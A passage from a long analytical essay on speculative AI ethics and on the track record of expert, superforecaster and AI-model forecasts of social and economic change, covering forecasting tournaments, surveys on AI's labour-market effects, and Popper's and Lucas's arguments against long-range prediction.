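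In 2006, Bostrom wrote that nobody could rule out human-level machine intelligence within 50 years, so it was important to consider the possibility. Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists, who demand absolute proof of evolution and, without it, treat their own doctrine as equally credible. Nordmann is right that a lack of proof that something is impossible does not make it likely. But after twenty years of progress in AI, Bostrom's advice seems better than Nordmann's, because a rule that excludes every technology without a clear path to it would have excluded AI.

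To support the second premise, Nordmann argues that brain implants that already affected patients' moods, and computers built into everyday surroundings, deserved more study than imaginary devices for reading thoughts. Whether speculation takes attention from such problems is an empirical question, since speculation could also attract people who then work on both kinds of problem. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that speculation can bring out values that ethicists would otherwise neglect, help them see an issue differently, and let them raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

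The third premise counts far more against version 4 of the thought experiment, in which brains are edited, than against the first three. Nordmann was writing about people with altered minds and bodies. We may be unable to judge what life is like for them, but it is much easier to imagine the life of a paralegal with an ordinary mind and no job.

Nordmann does not object to thought experiments as such. Philosophers can take an improbable scenario seriously enough to learn something about themselves without believing it. Hammerton reports that Bostrom gives two reasons for reading *Deep Utopia*. The first is that extreme cases work like a "philosophical particle accelerator", which reveals what our values consist of. The second is that civilisation seems to be approaching a critical juncture, for which we should prepare. Nordmann could accept the first reason without any evidence about AI,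 but the second requires evidence that the juncture is coming.

### What 81 papers left out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) checked whether writers on AI provide such evidence. In September 2024, they searched two academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI. They found 233, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and kept 81, all peer-reviewed. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

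Bareis and colleagues found many bold, poorly supported claims. Some authors assumed that AI would become conscious as its performance improved, without explaining why. Many gave precise probabilities or dates. One paper suggested that relying on language-model agents could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look like measurement and make authors look like experts on the future.

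They were most struck that almost none of the papers discussed the investment, chips, data centres, politics or companies on which AI development depends. AI seemed to advance by itself. An exception was a paper by David Thorstad, who questioned whether growth in AI's abilities could keep accelerating when transistors were becoming harder to shrink and research less productive.

This is good evidence of bad habits in one area of research. However, Bareis and colleagues give few counts and instead report their impressions of what was common and rare, so another team might describe the same papers more favorably. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish mostly in places the two databases do not cover. They also searched only for papers on existential risk, so their findings provide little evidence about the quality of research on jobs or inequality.

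The review of 81 papers concludes that the risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. That doesn't follow. If those papers argue badly for a danger, they give us little reason to believe in it, but the danger might still be real.

Bales's paper appeared after the search and avoids several of the faults. It describes the political and economic starting point, gives no spurious percentages, and doesn't rely on conscious machines. It does assume rapid progress in AI without arguing for it. Still, the comparison suggests that ethicists can speculate more carefully than they did in the reviewed papers. Bareis and colleagues accept that speculation can help break habits of thought, but they ask authors to start from facts about the world, such as who owns the computers.

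### How far ahead ethicists can see

The philosopher Seth Lazar's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes limiting speculation to futures within the *technological horizon*, meaning those we can understand reasonably well from what we know now. In these futures, AI systems are plausible extensions of today's, and society has roughly the laws, companies and customs it has now. If an ethicist invents both the AI system and the society, almost nothing constrains the result.

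Even inside the horizon, Lazar advises ethicists to look for features of a technology that would make good or bad outcomes more likely in its surroundings, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, a few large platforms already have great power over their users. If these companies also supply the AI agents that shop, book and negotiate for people, their power will tend to grow. A regulator or designer could reduce this hazard, for instance by making sure that people can use an agent from another supplier.

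Lazar argues that this kind of foresight is most useful when a technology is advancing rapidly, it can spread soon after its invention, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. The second condition is the most disputed for AI, but Lazar thinks that some uses need only a software update to reach billions of people. The fourth distinguishes AI from human cloning. Ethicists could do little more than advise for or against cloning, but they can also help decide how an AI system behaves.

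Lazar cites research on biased algorithms as evidence that foresight works. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed ways to prevent it. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared, which Lazar attributes to the warnings. This may be right, but the harm would also have been small if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. To test which explanation is correct, we could compare organisations that followed the advice with similar ones that ignored it.

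Lazar also rejects the charge that foresight feeds hype, arguing that a conditional statement about what AI would do doesn't claim that it will. This underestimates Nordmann's point. Even when an author states the "if" carefully, a newspaper may print only the "then", and readers may remember only that.

*Transformative AI* is a harder case. Lazar defines it as AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every part of society and whose abilities are difficult to foresee in detail. If it speeds up science enormously, asking what it will make possible is like asking what somebody would do with a genie's infinite wishes. This worry is close to Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge. Lazar thinks that whether such AI lies within the horizon depends on how similar the systems it comes from are to today's in relevant ways, and on how much the rest of the world has changed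 by the time it arrives.

Lazar answers yes to both, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree. The first answer has held up well since 2025, as companies have kept making AI more capable largely by extending language models. The second is plausible if transformative AI arrives within a decade, because constitutions, tax systems and large companies mostly change slowly.

But the second question is about the world when transformative AI arrives, while the running question is about the twenty years that follow. An ethicist can use today's institutions to work out what happens when AI first replaces most office workers, but fifteen years later, mass unemployment may have changed the tax system, the political parties and what people think they owe one another. The horizon therefore covers the arrival of transformative AI much better than the society that results. It also doesn't cover moral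 standards for long, since the technology may change them.

Lazar recognises that transformative AI makes it hard to hold the rest of society fixed, and describes three ways to proceed. The most cautious is to take a company's vision and look for its flaws. A company might plan to build a perfectly safe superintelligence but never consider how voters would control it. Such a system could obey every instruction from its owners and still leave citizens with no say over their own lives.

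A bolder approach is to look for assumptions in moral and political theories that advanced AI would make false. For example, "one person, one vote" works because people cannot copy themselves. If the law ever treated AI systems as persons, one could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election, each with a vote. Ethicists can identify this problem now without knowing when, or whether, such systems will exist.

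The most ambitious approach is to develop a moral or political theory for the transformed world. Lazar thinks this is more justified when the author explains each step from today's society to that world than when the author merely imagines the result. Even then, the theory's details would be only as reliable as the forecast they depend on.

For the running question, the more modest approaches seem more useful than a detailed constitution for 2050, which can wait until we know more about the people who would live under it. If AI can do most paid cognitive work by 2030, legislators may soon have to decide whether AI systems can own property, which decisions only a human may make, and whether people without jobs have a right to a share of what the machines produce. Philosophers can work out the options and their consequences now, while there is time to debate them.

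## How well experts forecast social change

How soon legislators must settle such questions depends on how AI affects jobs and incomes, and when. Governments usually ask experts to forecast this. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but researchers have compared many shorter-term forecasts about society, politics and technology with what happened.

### Social scientists against simple rules

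For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave teams of social scientists monthly data on 12 measures of American society and asked them to forecast each one. The measures were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each of the two main parties, political polarisation, and six measures of bias concerning African Americans, Asian Americans and women's careers. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams, some returning, used newer data to forecast the six months from November 2020.

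The researchers compared the teams with three rules that require no knowledge of society. One predicts the average of past values, another starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past, and the third extends the past trend in a straight line. In the first tournament, the social scientists beat all three rules on only one measure, openly expressed bias about women's careers. In the second, they did so on five, all about racial or gender bias. Their forecasts of polarisation in the second tournament were about twice as far off as those of the straight-line rule.

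On average, the scientists in the first tournament did no better than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. The scientists were more accurate on four of the measures, but the evidence for a difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

The Forecasting Collaborative measured forecast errors in multiples of the usual monthly change. If support for a party usually moves by one percentage point a month, a score of 5 means that a team's forecasts were off by five points on average. In the first tournament, the scientists' average score ranged from 1.04 on the easiest measure to 5.92 on the hardest.

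About half of the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that used past data did better, and simple statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. More confident teams were no more accurate. The more accurate teams' habits are worth copying, but team characteristics and methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy depended much more on which measure a team was forecasting.

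The pandemic complicates these results. The first teams had data only up to March 2020, when lockdowns were just beginning, and the murder of George Floyd set off protests about racism two months later. The average error fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six, even though forecasts usually get worse over longer periods. This happened because many measures jumped and then drifted back towards normal. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the period from November 2020 to April 2021 twice, and their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had seen half a year of pandemic data.

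The scientists would probably have been more accurate in a calmer year, but so would the simple rules. A year of upheaval may even be the better test for forecasting the effects of advanced AI, which would also push many measures outside their usual range. A more serious limitation is that the tournaments covered moods and attitudes in one country, not wages, employment or institutions.

### From one year to twenty-five

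The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the survey by Karger and colleagues, has studied longer forecasts since the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease, or no real change. The experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they were less accurate than simple extrapolation. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

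*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. One possible reason is that building a bomb takes years of preparation that specialists can follow, whereas a state can break up within months. Advanced AI may involve both gradual developments that specialists can follow, such as the construction of data centres, and sudden ones, such as a voter revolt over lost jobs.

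The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity, between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered questions with deadlines ranging from a few years away to the end of the century, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

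According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

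Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI had achieved by the time the questions closed.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
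| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, though not well. Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting progress too soon. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A forecaster who responded to the surprises in AI by expecting every technology to arrive sooner would have done worse on climate. None of the 38 questions covered AI's effect on employment or wages.

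### What economists and others expect from AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues covers those effects in the most detail, although nobody can score its main forecasts before 2030. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry, 25 who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They were paid, and spent an average of about eight hours on the questions.

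The respondents considered three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review like a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" scenario, described at the start, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

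The next table shows the median forecasts. It combines the two groups of AI professionals, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their analysis. "Overall" means the forecast that accounts for every level of progress. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before each date.

| Forecast for 2030, then 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, overall | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.4%, 2.8% |
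| Growth, rapid progress | 3.3%, 3.5% | 3.7%, 5.3% | 3.7%, 4.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% |
| Participation, overall | 61.0%, 58.3% | 61.1%, 60.0% | 62.0%, 58.2% | 62.0%, 60.0% |
| Participation, rapid progress | 59.1%, 55.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 59.0%, 54.6% | 60.6%, 57.7% |

The groups agree more than one would expect from public arguments about AI. Even the AI experts' growth forecast of 5.3% is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Economists attribute roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation under rapid AI progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI itself, and most of the rest to causes such as an ageing population.

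If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect the typical household to be richer and the country to be more unequal. They forecast that median household income will rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, after inflation. But they expect workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. They put unemployment at only 6%, which is compatible with falling labor force participation because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

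The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, about a seventh of the probability lay below a participation rate of 45%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance that rapid progress occurs and participation collapses to that level. A government that prepares for much less likely disasters might reasonably prepare for this one too.

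The economists' policy preferences were moderate, like their forecasts. About 72% supported retraining grants, and the median economist expected these to raise participation by one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Only 37% supported a basic income, which they expected to lower participation by two points. The public was more willing to try large programmes. For example, 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job, compared with 14% of economists.

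The survey has limitations. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people. Karger and colleagues corrected for differences in experience and location, which changed the results little, but they could not correct for unmeasured differences in interest or opinion. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The Forecasting Collaborative's results suggest that staying close to historical data is usually a good approach, but it would fail if advanced AI broke the trends.

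### Where the disagreement comes from

Two economists may forecast different rates of labor force participation for 2050 because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, or about what will happen to work at a given pace of progress. Suppose both expect participation of 60% without rapid AI progress and 50% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 59% and 55%, and the gap comes entirely from their views on AI's pace. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects participation of 62% without it and 60% with it, while the other expects 56% and 48%. Their overall forecasts are about 62% and 55%, and the gap comes entirely from their views on work.

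The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about AI's pace. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is useful here because the parts add up to the whole.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
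|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about outcomes in a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes in a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| An economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

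The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to picture than percentages of variance because it is measured in percentage points of participation. The total standard deviation for 2050 is 6.7 points. Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Disagreement about AI's pace corresponds to about 0.3 points.

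The second figure is so small because the middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and rapid progress lowers expected participation by only about 3.5 points in the earlier estimate. Moving from 6.7% to 20% therefore changes the overall forecast by less than half a point.

However, the analysis combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about outcomes. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. For growth in 2030, the median forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%. We estimate that this spread in probabilities would account for between 1% and 2% of the total variance, far less than the 16.1% attributed to disagreement about outcomes.

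The forecasts for 2050 have a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists who both assume moderate progress by then may imagine very different AI systems in 2050. About four fifths of the disagreement about participation in 2050 concerns worlds without rapid progress by 2030. Some of that disagreement may therefore still be about how fast AI advances, and some may be about ageing or immigration. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could have pictured different abilities under the same label. But the respondents' written reasons suggest that most who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming better software and slower progress in robotics.

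Economists who agree about AI still expect noticeably different growth in 2030, so the result is strongest for that year. In both years, though, the largest part of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so most of them could change their minds considerably without contradicting their survey answers.

### How the forecasts have moved

A single survey cannot show whether experts learn from events. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale up to 10 where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9.

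The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average answer of experts who took part both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their answers by less than a point.

The same wave defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical work in every profession, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates are much later than the 2030 in the running question, so experts who hold them would consider its condition unlikely. But judging by the 2022 tournament, such dates are more likely to be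 too late than too early.

Another forecast from that wave already looks too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how many hours they take a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new model. The median expert expected the figure to reach 8 hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

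METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the length of tasks AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew equally fast from May, it would have reached 8 hours around October 2026. This estimate is rough because the two measures may not grow at the same rate, but even if it were off by a few months, the experts' forecast would still be years too late.

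The most relevant forecasts about political power come from the ninth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. Respondents who gave higher numbers mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression. Another possible reason, based on the wage models discussed earlier, is that governments might need their citizens less. In the tenth wave, on AI's benefits, forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy, but they had doubts about well-being, as reflected in the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's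 summary, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Some of the panel's numbers are easy to misread. In the first waves, the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each AI scenario as the best description of 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. But if everyone expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", they might all be sure that the panel will be split, which is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance. The institute revised its wording after readers objected (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

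### Old predictions about jobs

Some predictions that machines will take over office work are now old enough to check. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known one in September 2013, in *The Future of Employment*. With help from AI researchers, they judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using official data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each requires. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%), perhaps within "a decade or two".

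Thirteen years later, far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared. US unemployment was 7.2% when the paper came out and 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Frey and Osborne gave paralegals a 94% probability of automation, but the number of paralegals grew by more than a fifth in the following decade, according to official statistics.

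This comparison is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne than it seems, because they estimated what machines would be able to do, not how many jobs employers would cut, and the second decade runs until 2033. The 47% is therefore hard to refute, and also a poor guide to employment. Small changes in method also affected the estimate. In 2016, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* by the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. They analysed individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, and put only about 9% of jobs at high risk.

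We can judge the ranking of occupations sooner. The algorithm gave waiters the same 94% as paralegals, and gave software developers about 4%. Software is now among the work that AI does best, and restaurants still employ waiters. Frey and Osborne were widely misread on job losses, but they also seem to have been wrong about which abilities would be hard for machines. Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations were unrelated to a newer measure of exposure to AI. Either the economists have learned not to equate exposure with job losses, or they are ignoring useful information.

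More recent predictions have had little time to come true. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A year and a half later, there is no sign of such a rise, but the period he gave runs until 2030. An analysis by the Yale Budget Lab in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

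Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, suggests that AI's effect on jobs might come late because companies have tended to wait for economic downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If he is right, steady employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence about AI's effect, and the next recession will be a better test. Researchers would then have to separate jobs lost to AI from those that any recession destroys, for example by checking whether firms rehire for the same posts when demand returns.

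Even ordinary forecasts of unemployment were somewhat off. Economists surveyed by Bloomberg in December 2025 expected the rate to stay elevated through almost all of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *For Americans Seeking Jobs, 2025 Was Rough and 2026 Will Be Too*, 2025). In mid-2026, the average forecast from a panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) was about 4.4% for the end of the year. Only the most optimistic quarter of the panel expected the rate to ease towards 4%, and not until mid-2027, but it was already 4.0% in November 2026. An error of 0.4 percentage points is small, but the panel was forecasting only half a year ahead.

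### AI systems as forecasters

If human experts struggle, governments might ask AI systems for forecasts instead. Vivalt found that language models already predict the results of economics experiments well. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests them on two kinds of questions about real events. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from forecasting websites and often concern unique events, such as the outcome of a negotiation.

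Contests often score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench and superforecasters scored 0.081. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5, and someone who always gave it 72% would score about the same as the superforecasters.

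By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

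Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and compares newer AI systems with that fixed record. Since the newer systems answer newer questions, the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on those questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

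Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. People can also use AI now, so superforecasters may be better in 2026 than they were in 2024. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members.

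Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old answers by having people and AI systems enter its contests at the same time. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a bot that combined a Google model with a news search came 37th of 551. A similar bot with an Anthropic model came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

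Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the human team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Given these results and those from ForecastBench, it is reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

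Comparisons on political questions would be more relevant to AI's social effects. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies. One company made its forecasts in mid-June and another in July, while the Metaculus figures date from August, so later forecasters had more news to draw on. A fair comparison would collect all the forecasts on the same day.

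### Why short questions do not settle long ones

A good record on short-range questions, whether a person's or a machine's, may not help us decide whose view of 2050 to trust. In a first test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

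The participation rate shows part of the reason. If it falls evenly from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, it drops by about 0.014 percentage points a month, compared with about 0.025 if it falls to 55%. After a month the two futures differ by about 0.01 points, but the government publishes the rate only to the nearest 0.1. Someone who predicts no change from month to month will score very well in either future without knowing which is coming.

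Short-range questions also reward different skills from long-range ones. A forecaster can do well on next month's inflation by finding the latest data and knowing how much inflation usually moves. For 2050, the forecaster has to judge whether new jobs will replace old ones, or whether voters will accept a basic income. Forecasters also get less practice at long-range questions, because they can learn from hundreds of monthly questions in a few years but from only one or two twenty-year questions in a career.

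Some short-term questions are more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Each year's benchmark results can therefore help show who is right about the pace of AI progress. But in Karger and colleagues' analysis, disagreement about pace explains little of the disagreement about the economy, so even perfect benchmark forecasts would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved.

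To test long-range forecasts sooner, researchers need questions on which different theories of the economy give different answers within a few years. For example, a forecaster who expects displaced office workers to find jobs quickly and one who expects them to leave the labour force could each predict how many paralegals laid off in 2027 will be working a year later, and at what pay. If a third of them had found no job after a year, that would be evidence against the first forecaster's view well before 2050.

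The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030, including one about labour force participation across OECD countries. Karger and colleagues' first forecasts can be checked around the same time. Their median economist expects American participation at the start of 2030 to be 61.5% after slow AI progress and about 59% after rapid progress, a difference large enough to measure. If AI by then matches the rapid scenario and participation is still above 61%, the economists will have overestimated how quickly AI affects work, though their forecasts for 2050 could still be right.

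## Why long-range social prediction may fail in principle

Practice, better data and help from AI could all make forecasters more accurate, but some philosophers and social scientists argue that parts of a society's future would remain unpredictable however skilled forecasters became. Each of their arguments rules out only some forecasts.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have refuted "historicism" on logical grounds. Historicism is the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course, as astronomers predict eclipses. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the argument in five steps.

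1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theoretical science of history can exist alongside theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The main support for the second step is that anyone who could fully describe a discovery of 2040 today would already have made it. Popper also believed he could prove that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. According to the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he explicitly included calculating machines, so the argument would also apply to an AI forecaster.

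McDonough's example is Malthus, who expected mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

The third step claims more than the first two support. New knowledge can strongly influence history and still barely affect parts of it. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 is already over 40, so unless medicine greatly extends life, demographers can estimate the number of pensioners without foreseeing any discovery. Popper accepted this limit and claimed only that we cannot predict developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them.

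The second step is also about the content of discoveries, which forecasters often don't need to know. In 2015, nobody could have described the design of today's language models, but a forecaster could still have said that computers would probably write good prose by 2030.

Popper defended conditional predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and modern society is neither. An economist can still make conditional predictions, such as what a particular tax cut would do over the next year.

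Popper agreed that observing trends can be useful, but denied that they can support a prediction, because a trend may end when the conditions behind it change. This is too strict for forecasters who use probabilities. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the recent growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete will last another year is not claiming to have found a law.

Popper's argument therefore rules out confident, unconditional descriptions of a distant society, such as a full account of the economy in 2050. The running question avoids part of the problem because it takes as given one piece of future knowledge, what AI can do by 2030. But it leaves open what those AI systems will go on to discover. If they speed up science, the argument is much stronger against a forecast for 2045 than against one for 2032.

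### Lucas and the change of regime

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. His argument is now called the Lucas critique.

1. A statistical model records how people behaved under past policies.
2. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect from policy.
3. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes behaviour.
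4. Therefore the old statistical relationship may give wrong answers about the new policy.

Suppose households spread any gain they expect evenly over the next 50 months. The government sends each household a surprise payment of $1,000, and economists observe that spending rises by $20 a month. They conclude that each $1,000 adds $20 a month for 50 months.

The government then announces a permanent basic income of $1,000 a month. The economists add up the effects of the separate payments and predict that spending will rise by $20 in the first month, $240 in the twelfth, and $1,000 only in the fiftieth. But households, whose habits have not changed, now expect $50,000 over the next 50 months, so they spend an extra $1,000 in the first month.

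The usual remedy is to model the habit instead of the statistical relationship. An economist who knew the 50-month rule would have predicted both results correctly. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested a version of this idea with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive an economy's path from assumptions about what people want and what firms can produce. Neural networks trained on data from simulated economies predicted ordinary conditions well, but their errors grew up to about 40-fold after extreme shocks.

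Xu then trained the same kinds of network on simulated data that also covered rare events and other policies. Errors after extreme shocks roughly halved. Errors under new policies fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in the economies where the policy led to conditions missing from the original data. However, the DSGE models also supplied the correct answers in these tests, so the results show how much a true theory can help when the rules change, but not whether we have a true theory of an economy with advanced AI.

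Another reply is that old relationships can survive a modest policy change because the public takes a long time to notice it, as earlier economists cited in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) argued. That may justify using past data to study a small change in interest rates, but not to forecast the effects of advanced AI, which people would almost certainly notice.

When AI agents enter an economy, the regime can change without any government action. Students who expect AI to take over legal work may avoid law school even if no policy changes. This is still the kind of change Lucas described, in which the same people respond to new expectations. But if AI agents also start to buy goods, set prices and negotiate wages, the decision-makers change too, and a model of stable human habits no longer helps.

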